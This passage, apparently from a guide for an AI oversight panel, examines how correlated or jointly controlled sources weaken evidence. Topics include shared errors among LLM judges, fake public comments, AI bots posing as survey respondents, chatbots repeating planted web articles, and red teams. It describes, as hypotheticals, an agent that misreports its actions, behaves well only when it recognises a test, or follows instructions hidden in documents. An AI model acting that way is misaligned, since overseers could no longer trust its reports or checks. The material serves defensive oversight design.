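Starting from even odds, if two channels that one party might control both report that the system is safe, the panel can be 82% sure that it is. If the two channels have separate risks of being controlled, the panel can be 92% sure. The third channel adds nothing in the first case, and ten agreeing channels would be weaker evidence than two. Ten honest channels would all clear a safe system only about 60% of the time, so if all ten do, the ratio falls back to 3.4 and the chance that someone controls them rises from 20% to about 46%. A panel should therefore be suspicious when many fallible sources agree perfectly.

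Disagreement is informative too. If one channel says "safe" and another says "unsafe", a common controller who always wants approval can't be in charge, so both reports are honest. The panel's estimate that the system is safe would then be 35%. (A controller who understood this might stage an occasional quarrel.)

The panel should therefore count the parties that control its sources rather than the sources themselves. Before giving a second report any weight, staff should name the people, companies and systems that could have steered both reports, and estimate the chance that one of them did. This shared risk limits the reports' combined weight, and reducing it from 20% to 5% raises the limit from 5 to 20.

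The right-hand column assumes that the sources' honest mistakes are independent as well. For AI advisors, this is a poor assumption.

### How separate AI advisors are

A panel might have language models from three companies read the same evaluation, and approve the agent only if all three rate it as safe. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among the 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

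Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller group of models, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A panel that judged independence by company name would have counted these models as two separate advisors.

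*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would, then divides that excess by the largest excess possible. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even though the paper compared only models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model, made by Meta, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The study can't show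 that similarity caused the favouritism, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable. Still, the result is a reason to worry about an AI advisor that shares the agent's blind spots and reads the agent's account of its own work.

Later studies translate these correlations into an effective number of advisors. If *n* advisors' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their combined opinion is about as precise as that of

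*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. The ceiling resembles the one for common control, although here it limits the precision of an average and there a likelihood ratio.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of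 people are roughly twice as independent, but this is only a rough guide because the panels were simulated from pooled answers.

Newer models may be worse in this respect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, on 400 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

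These tests used short questions with agreed answers, and the figures may differ for a safety evaluation. But the same pattern appears in numerical estimation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), estimates from different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them provided only as much information as about 1.65 independent estimates.

Correlated errors could make agreement between advisors weaker evidence that a system is safe. If nobody controls either of two advisors and their errors are independent, both would pass an unsafe system 1% of the time, and two "safe" reports would be 90 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both would pass an unsafe system 6% of the time, and the ratio would be 15. If each advisor also has its own 20% chance of being controlled, the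 same correlation lowers the ratio from 11.8 to 8.5.

### Where a second model does help

Using a different model has some value. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. The difference might partly reflect how many problems each model reports, so the paper presents it as a descriptive result, not a test. Still, it suggests that a panel should ask AI advisors to look for faults rather than vote. A person can check any fault an advisor finds, and the finding is useful even if the other advisors missed it. If three models vote to approve, they could all have missed the same fault.

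Choosing models of different brands is an unreliable way to get different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as Google's own models did with one another. The errors of a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A mixed group of 11 models voted correctly on 91.5% of the 400 pairs tested, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so adding an advisor because it is different can make the majority vote less accurate.

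A low correlation between judges can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a subgroup of judges failing together, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the ten judges look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. So if someone corrupted a few of the panel's advisors, the average correlation might still be low.

None of these studies measured control, and who developed a model matters much more for control than for honest errors. A company controls both of its models even if they rarely make the same mistake. Models from different companies can also have something in common that an outsider could exploit. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists shared training data, similar methods of final training, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. More simply,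 someone could plant an instruction in a report that all three models read, and all three may follow it.

### Programs written apart

Software engineers facing this problem decades ago proposed "N-version programming", in which separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

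In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 trial cases. They then ran every version on a million new cases and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

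Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately go wrong in the same places. This may partly explain why capable AI models share errors, since the easy mistakes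 disappear first.

The experiment covered one small program written by students. Supporters of the method criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccurate statements in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. An oversight body has a milder version of this problem. It can measure how often two advisors err together on ordinary questions, but it will seldom have enough examples of rare, serious deception to do the same for those cases.

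### Traitors and rivals

Computer scientists have also asked how many honest participants a group needs if some members lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. One commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

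Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and the other lieutenant claims to have been told "retreat", either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If a lieutenant is lying, each loyal one has two true reports against one false one. If the commander sent different orders, the three lieutenants end up with the same list and make the same choice. In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

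The panel of seven could therefore tolerate two dishonest members when the members compare what an evaluator told each of them. This works only if every message arrives unaltered, the recipient knows who sent it, everyone can notice when a message is missing, and no more than two members are compromised. If all seven use an AI assistant that one outsider controls, all seven may be compromised even though they are honest.

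If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the 3*f* + 1 requirement disappears. An evaluator can easily do this by digitally signing its report and sending a copy to every member, so that neither staff nor the developer can change it unnoticed. Members can then verify who sent the report, but not that it is true. The theorem guarantees only that honest generals act on the same information, and if the commander is a traitor, they may all agree on a disastrous order.

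In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied a more hopeful case, in which the sources are openly biased. The parties can leave facts out but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they claim. A well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may need only one such party. If she knows that the developer counted false accounts but its submission gives no figure, she assumes the figure is bad, so the developer does better to disclose any figure that isn't the worst possible. A less expert decision-maker can still reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever a missing fact would change the outcome, one of them gains by revealing it.

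A rival company's expert would have good reason to tell the panel about the three false accounts, but the expert would need access to the evaluator's worksheets, and the panel would need to be able to check the claim. The rival may still say nothing if its own agent has the same fault or if all the developers prefer lenient tests. In that case, an insurer or an association of customers would be a better opponent.

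Channels with opposed interests also help when the panel can't tell whether a channel is controlled. Suppose one channel has a 20% chance of being controlled by someone who wants approval, and another has an independent 20% chance of being controlled by someone who wants refusal. If both report "safe", the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 33, compared with 11.8 if both channels might be slanted towards approval. If the first reports "safe" and the second "unsafe", the ratio is about 0.9, which should barely change the panel's view. Such splits will be common, so members should expect to have someone examine the evidence.

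### Choosing the sources

Staff can start with the few claims in the provenance register that would change the vote. For each claim, they list the available sources and record who developed any AI involved, where the data came from, who paid, and what method the source used. Then they write down who could have steered the result. The list below is for the claim that the agent reports its own actions honestly.

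| Source | Data | Who pays | Method | Who could steer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report | Developer's copy of the 400-task log | The panel | People, helped by the developer's model | The developer, the agent |
| AI advisor from another company | The same log | The panel | Language model | The developer, the agent, the other company |
| Professor's testimony | The evaluator's worksheets | A university, with $80,000 from the developer | Reading by hand | The developer, the agent |
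| Customers' server records | What the agent did in ordinary use | The customers | Clerks compare records with the agent's reports | The customers |
| Panel engineer's trial | 50 new tasks on the panel's own computers | The panel | Direct observation, without AI | Panel staff |

The first three sources depend on a log that the agent could write to and the developer copied, so if they agree, the panel should treat them as one source. The customers' records and the engineer's trial are separate from that log and from each other, which gives the panel five sources in three independent groups. This holds only if the agent can't alter the customers' records either. The table also doesn't show that if the agent can recognise a test, it may behave well for both the evaluator and the engineer. Only the customers' records would then show how it behaves outside tests.

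The panel should pick at least one source from each group, and at least two that involve no AI. A clerk who compares the agent's statement "I changed no files" with a server record may make mistakes out of boredom or carelessness, but she won't share a language model's blind spots or obey an instruction hidden in a document. If the panel uses several AI advisors, staff can give them 100 to 200 questions with known answers and count the errors they share. Kohli found that the estimate of independence stabilized by about 200 items. The questions should resemble the panel's real work, and staff should check which advisors fail together as well as the average rate of shared errors.

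The sources must then stay separate. Each should send its findings directly to the panel before seeing anyone else's, because an evaluator who reads another's draft may adopt its conclusions. They should not use the same AI assistant to write up their results. Staff should also recheck that the sources are independent when a supplier changes, since two advisors that were separate last year may now use the same company's model.

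### What separation costs

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that producing *N* independent versions of a program costs around *N* times as much as producing one, and that this was always a major obstacle. Language models have made extra versions cheap, but cheap versions from similar models are the most likely to share errors. Knight and Leveson expected engineers to duplicate only the most critical parts of a system. A panel can similarly pay for separate sources only on the claims that decide the vote.

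Independent sources are often weaker. If the agent gives a false account in 3 of every 400 tasks, the engineer's 50 tasks have only a 31% chance of including one. She would need about 400 tasks for a 95% chance. But a weak independent source can add more evidence than a strong one that may share a controller with the first. Suppose a manual check clears 95% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, and has a 5% chance of being controlled, independent of whether the original evaluator is. Adding this check raises the likelihood ratio from 3.4 for one "safe" report to 7.6 for two. Adding a second expert evaluator under the same possible controller as the first would raise it only to 4.4.

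More sources also mean more false alarms. If three honest sources each clear 95% of safe systems and their errors are independent, a panel that requires all three to agree would hold up about one in seven safe systems. Anyone who wanted a refusal would also need to corrupt only one source. Each extra evaluator also gains access to the developer's secrets. Having them all work in the same secure room on the developer's premises would protect those secrets, but it would put the sources back under one party's control.

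## Weighing public comments, polls and press coverage

Customers' records are useful to the panel because customers have no reason to protect the developer. The general public is a less reliable source than it seems, because a company can pose as thousands of strangers. One American campaign did this for about 50 cents per identity.

An oversight body still has reasons to listen to the public. People accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it, and American agencies generally have to invite comments on proposed rules. A commenter or a journalist may also notice a fault that testers missed. Less admirably, officials may want to point to public support for something they already intend to do. The public can't settle technical questions, though. A poll can show how much risk people will accept from an AI agent, but not whether the agent describes its actions honestly.

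### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing "net neutrality", the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular content. It received more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Law & Crime, which quotes her report.

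The broadband industry secretly spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign's contractors were supposed to recruit supporters, mostly through adverts that ran beside offers such as discounted children's films. Instead, they attached real people's names and details to comments those people had never agreed to send. One of the people named had been dead for seven years. The industry group believed the support would give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

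James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm directly knew about the fraud. A developer that hires a firm to drum up support for its AI agent might also be unaware of fraud, so the panel can't rely on even a sincere denial from the developer.

Supporters of net neutrality also sent fake comments. One college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

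Repeated wording was one easy sign to spot at the time. The seven most common texts made up 38% of all the comments, according to a Pew summary that YubaNet republished. Checking for repeated wording would be much less effective now, because a language model can word every comment differently. Looking for real names didn't help even then. Next TV's *Survey* (2017) reported an analysis in which most of the "verifiable" comments favoured repeal, which may partly reflect the industry contractors' use of real people's details.

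Six of the contractors agreed to pay a total of about $5 million, the last three in 2023, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The FCC had voted for repeal long before then.

### The Southern California emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Items on the board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology.

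The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, and he didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff became suspicious of the emails. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it couldn't draw a conclusion.

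An opinion piece on ArcaMax by supporters of the rules said that "a majority of respondents" had disowned their comments. This is true, but the majority was three of the five people who responded. Another 167 never answered, so the share of all 172 who hadn't written their comments could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

The text of the messages isn't enough to tell whether they are genuine. A file of opposition messages from South Coast AQMD (2025) includes a two-sentence complaint about costs and a formal letter that cites both rules by number, and either could be genuine.

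CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign and says it got the messages by contacting more than half a million people. The Sierra Club campaigner quoted by Takemura supported the rules and doesn't believe the denial. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). For an oversight body, whether the named people agreed to write matters more than whether AI was used, since the contractors of 2017 faked millions of comments without today's language models.

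It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform made the difference, but consultants have a reason to exaggerate their success. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. Still, the vote was 7–5, so two members could have reversed it by changing their minds.

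### Reasons before numbers

American agencies must consider what a comment says rather than who sent it, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An oversight body can apply this principle by having staff list each distinct claim in the comments once, however many people make it. If a claim could change the vote, staff enter it in the provenance register and check it like any other.

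Suppose the panel receives 9,000 comments praising the AI agent and 40 criticising it. In one of the 40, a customer writes that the agent changed her invoices and then told her it hadn't. Her comment deserves more of the staff's time than the 9,000, because it describes the fault the panel most needs to know about and her server records can confirm it.

Staff can't read 20,000 comments closely, but reading 300 at random gives them a 95% chance of finding any given claim that at least 1% of commenters make. They would probably miss a claim that only one commenter makes. The comment form should therefore have a separate box for specific incidents, and a person should read everything in it. A language model can help group the rest, but a comment could contain hidden instructions to the model, so staff should compare its groups with the 300 comments they read themselves.

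An attacker can also invent reasons, and could fill the incident box with thousands of plausible stories. Asking for a date and a document, such as a log or invoice, makes this harder, although AI can forge documents too. If there are still too many incidents to investigate, staff should check a random sample.

### How many denials are too many

Sometimes the number of comments will influence members regardless of the rules. Staff then need to find out whether the people named on the comments wrote them. They should divide the comments into batches by how they were submitted and which side they supported, draw 100 names at random from each batch, and ask each person, "Did you write this message or agree to send it?" They should try to use a postal address or telephone number from an independent source, because someone who supplied a false email address may also control it and could answer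 "yes".

A few people will normally deny making comments they did make, because they forget what they sent or clicked on. GAO emailed more than 10,000 randomly selected commenters, according to Reg Report's *Did you say that?* (2019). GAO reported that, depending on which of the ten agencies it studied, 5% to 30% of people with an email address on a comment said they hadn't made it, and 48% to 87% confirmed that they had. Some of those denials probably reflected fraud, so 30% is a generous allowance for forgetting.

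Suppose the panel accepts batches in which up to 30% of the people named would deny their comments. If exactly 30% would, a random sample of 100 would include 39 or more denials only about 3% of the time, so the panel can set a batch aside at 39 denials. This rule would catch 99% of batches in which half the comments are fake, but only 62% of those in which 40% are fake. If the panel's own records show that 10% of its commenters normally deny their comments, it can set a batch aside at 16 denials.

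This calculation assumes that all 100 people answer. If some don't, 39 denials are still enough to set the batch aside. If at least 62 people confirm, the panel can accept the batch, because at most 38 others could have denied writing. With any other result, the batch is unverified and members should ignore its size. The Southern California emails and the comments at some of GAO's agencies would be unverified.

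Setting a batch aside means disregarding the number of people it supposedly represents but still checking its factual claims. Otherwise, a developer could get its critics' comments thrown out by sending thousands of obvious fakes that agree with them. Dividing the comments into batches limits this tactic but doesn't prevent it, since a careful saboteur would submit the fakes through the same route the genuine critics use.

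### People who need to stay anonymous

Some of the people who know most about an AI agent can't safely sign their comments. An engineer at the developer might lose her job, and a customer might be breaking a contract. Others may be frightened by a government letter asking what they wrote. US law doesn't require agencies to collect or verify commenters' identities, and a strict identity check could leave a panel hearing mostly from people who risk nothing by commenting.

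An oversight body can assess the reasons in a comment without knowing who wrote it. If an anonymous engineer writes that the agent can edit its own log, the panel's engineer can test the claim. Identity matters only when the body counts comments, so it can let people choose whether to give contact details. It would count only the comments that include them, and might send those commenters a letter. It would still check the claims in anonymous comments.

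For people who do give their details, a clerk can hold them separately from the comments and delete them once the checks are over. Members and the public never need to see them. But secrecy also makes it harder for people to find comments falsely sent in their names. In November 2017, New York's attorney general set up a website where people could search the FCC comments for their own names and report misuse, which was possible because the comments were public (Pullen, 2017). An oversight body could instead offer a private search, in which someone proves who she is and sees only the messages sent in her name.

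Some people won't trust a clerk's promise of confidentiality, and a court might order the oversight body to hand over its records. People with this concern can ask a lawyer or a trade union to pass on what they know, but the oversight body then has to decide whether to trust the intermediary.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Even genuine commenters choose to take part, and they usually feel more strongly about the issue than other people. To learn what the wider public thinks, the panel needs a poll. The cheapest polls pay people to answer questions online, and AI agents can now pose as respondents.

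*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that took on an invented person's age, education and home state, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. When a survey asked for something easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution, the program nearly always declined. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the close 2024 presidential race, which had about 1,600 respondents each.

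Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's program only had to complete a survey it was given. To distort a real poll, an agent would need to build a believable account on a survey platform that watches for coordinated activity, and Westwood never tested that. They also complain that he withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, a survey platform.

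Prolific also funded a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify this, because Prolific hasn't let them use its detection tool.

The most useful measurements come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Of these, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. Online, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk respondents seemed much more tolerant of using AI to answer surveys than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer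 statistically significant once the people who failed were removed.

Some of the failures may come from people who paste in a chatbot's answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that in one pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), commercial agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys that weren't meant for them. But Westwood's program, which had instructions to act like a person, always claimed to be human when asked.

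One agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues escaped detection completely, but its designer knew the tests and could practise on them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people who cheat for money would use such an agent, because it cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. A developer seeking approval for its product, however, doesn't need to profit from the survey, and 52 fake responses would cost it $324. The developer would still have to get its accounts into the sample and learn the tests, so a body that uses an online poll should keep the tests secret and change them each time.

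### Asking people chosen at random

Westwood thinks polls are probably immune to this attack if the pollster chooses people from address lists or by dialling random telephone numbers. A developer would need to control about 1% of all addresses in the country to put ten of its own people into a random sample of 1,000.

The panel should hire a polling firm that does no work for developers. The firm draws addresses from a complete list of homes and mails each a paper questionnaire, asking the adult with the next birthday to fill it in. Interviewers visit the homes that don't reply. Someone with no stake in the decision writes the questions, and half the sample gets a differently worded version to show whether the wording affects the answers. The firm publishes both versions and the response rate.

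A random-sample poll with 1,000 respondents should be within about three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, if the people who reply are like those who don't. Often they aren't, and the poll takes weeks or months. It also doesn't show where people got their opinions, so if an AI-driven campaign has persuaded half the country that the agent is safe, the panel will see only how many people believe it.

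Most people will never have heard of the agent, so their poll answers may be little more than guesses. A citizens' panel gives a small random group time to learn. Staff might write to 10,000 random addresses, then draw 40 people from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. The organisers pay the members for several weekends. The members question the developer, its critics and some of its users, discuss the evidence without using AI tools, and write down their recommendations and reasons.

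A group of forty people is too small to measure public opinion. If 60% of them favour approval, the figure for the whole public could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Their reasons are more useful. The panel might learn, for example, that most of them would accept an agent that makes mistakes but not one that hides them. The group also depends on what the organisers give it to read, so staff need to trace the claims in its briefing papers to their sources, as they do for the panel's own. Keeping the group members' names private until they finish makes them harder to lobby.

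### Articles written for machines

A staff member preparing the panel's press summary might ask a chatbot how people have reacted to the agent. Chatbots that search the web can repeat what someone has planted there. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian sites that had published some 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

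NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). In 48% of cases, they correctly identified the claims as disinformation, but sometimes still cited the misleading sites. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice wrote in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that the network may intend chatbots to reproduce its propaganda.

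Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of this in a small study. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on the subject, which leaves a "data void". NewsGuard also based its figure on answers about claims it already knew the network had spread, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users see propaganda.

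The dispute is about what the Russian network intends and how well it works, but an oversight body is vulnerable under either explanation because few people will have written about a new AI agent before the panel votes on it. If only a dozen web pages discuss whether the agent follows instructions, a developer or a rival could write half of them in an afternoon.

A person should compile the press summary from the articles themselves. For each one, staff note who published it, whether the site existed before the developer applied for approval, and where the reporter got the information. Thirty articles that rely on one press release count as one source. If staff use a chatbot to find articles, they should open every link and leave out anything they can't trace. This will exclude some honest bloggers, but those with first-hand knowledge can still send a comment.

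### Knowing what is normal

The Southern California emails stood out because staff knew how few comments they usually received. An oversight body should count comments, complaints and press articles each week and record their sources, starting well before any controversial decision. Staff could investigate whenever a count reaches, say, five times its usual level.

A sudden rise in comments can happen without fraud. A television comedian who urged viewers to write in probably caused an earlier surge of net-neutrality comments, in 2014, according to research cited by Pew Research Center (2017). Staff should look for an event that could explain the rise and check whether other signals moved with it. If an agent has started deleting customers' files, for example, refund requests and calls to the developer's helpline should rise too. If only the comments rise, staff should contact a sample of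 the people who supposedly wrote them.

A campaign can avoid attention by adding a few more comments each week until the higher volume looks normal. Staff should therefore compare each month's comment count with the count from the same month a year earlier, as well as with the previous month's.

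## Running red teams that decision-makers must answer

Staff who notice a suspicious surge in comments, or find three false accounts in a worksheet, still have to persuade the panel that it matters, and members who have already made up their minds can explain away almost any evidence. A red team is a group assigned to find faults in a conclusion or the process that produced it. Arguing against a draft decision takes different skills from testing whether a forged briefing would get past the staff, so an oversight body should treat these as two jobs and probably give them to different people.

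### Israel's devil's advocate

Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, but explained it away because its officers believed that Egypt would not go to war without more air power and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. After an official inquiry, military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own conclusions. The unit was nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, from an Aramaic saying that means "the opposite turned out to be true", according to Al Majalla. It had access to the same intelligence as the research branch it contradicted.

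By 2023, Israeli military intelligence's red team had shrunk to a civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024). The army had also lowered the rank of the team's commander, according to Bar's *7 October* (2024).

The head of the unit nevertheless seems to have seen the danger. In notes to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September 2023, he argued that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. He made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day. He thought Hamas was reacting to Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and to signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people.

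This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites Channel 12. By then he had reason to make his warnings sound clear, but he gave dates and described the recipients, who could have contradicted him.

Others had more direct evidence. A non-commissioned officer in signals intelligence, known as "V", warned that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion plan that Israel had already obtained. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary".

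The Israeli army published its own investigations in February 2025. They found that intelligence officers had assumed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, according to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025). Evidence against this assumption kept arriving until a few hours before the attack, but the officers didn't use it to reconsider. In November, a committee of experts led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. It concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise, Israel National News reports. Senior officers had warned during 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening, but the army did not change its readiness.

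These findings have limits. *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) reports critics' complaints that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. Turgeman's committee judged a few of the inquiries unsatisfactory. It also found that the army had not adequately investigated what an oversight body would most like to understand, which is how the army handled intelligence reports over the years.

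The devil's advocate's job may be part of the explanation. Al Majalla writes that the unit would say the opposite of the general opinion. A leader would then receive a dissent whether or not Hamas was about to attack, so the dissent's existence alone was not evidence either way (it had a likelihood ratio of 1). The reasons in the officer's notes may have been excellent, but his readers had to study them to find out. To judge how foolish it was to ignore him, we would also need to know how many of his unit's earlier warnings had been false alarms.

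A challenger's dissent is more informative when she is free to agree with the majority. Suppose she dissents in 80% of cases where the majority is wrong and 20% of cases where it is right. Her dissent is then four times as likely when the majority is wrong, so a panel that had estimated a 10% chance of being wrong should raise that estimate to about 31%.

Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have helped the unit, because leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. No senior leader is known to have asked for an alternative analysis of Gaza until the morning of the attack, after aides woke the chief of staff at 3:30.

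### Team B

American intelligence also failed to predict the 1973 war. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus, as Marchio (2023) recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*. His staff spent most of 1974 asking senior officials how it might work. Some replied that an appointed advocate would take increasingly extreme positions because everyone would know he was playing a role. Another asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that the analysts didn't believe. The staff noticed that managers tended to prefer the options least likely to have a real effect.

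In February 1975 a general on Colby's staff proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

The better-known American experiment began when the president's intelligence advisory board, which was outside the agencies, pressed for a competing analysis of Soviet weapons. The new director, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Government analysts formed the "A" teams, and Bush and a committee of the board chose three "B" teams to challenge them. Two of the B teams studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and worked constructively and without publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied the much broader question of Soviet aims. Marchio describes its report as a long polemic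 intended to discredit the government's analysts. Someone promptly leaked it, and opponents of better relations with Moscow used it to support their case.

Pipes's team dismissed inconvenient evidence in much the same way as Nosenko's accusers. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had a working system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean Moscow had already deployed one.

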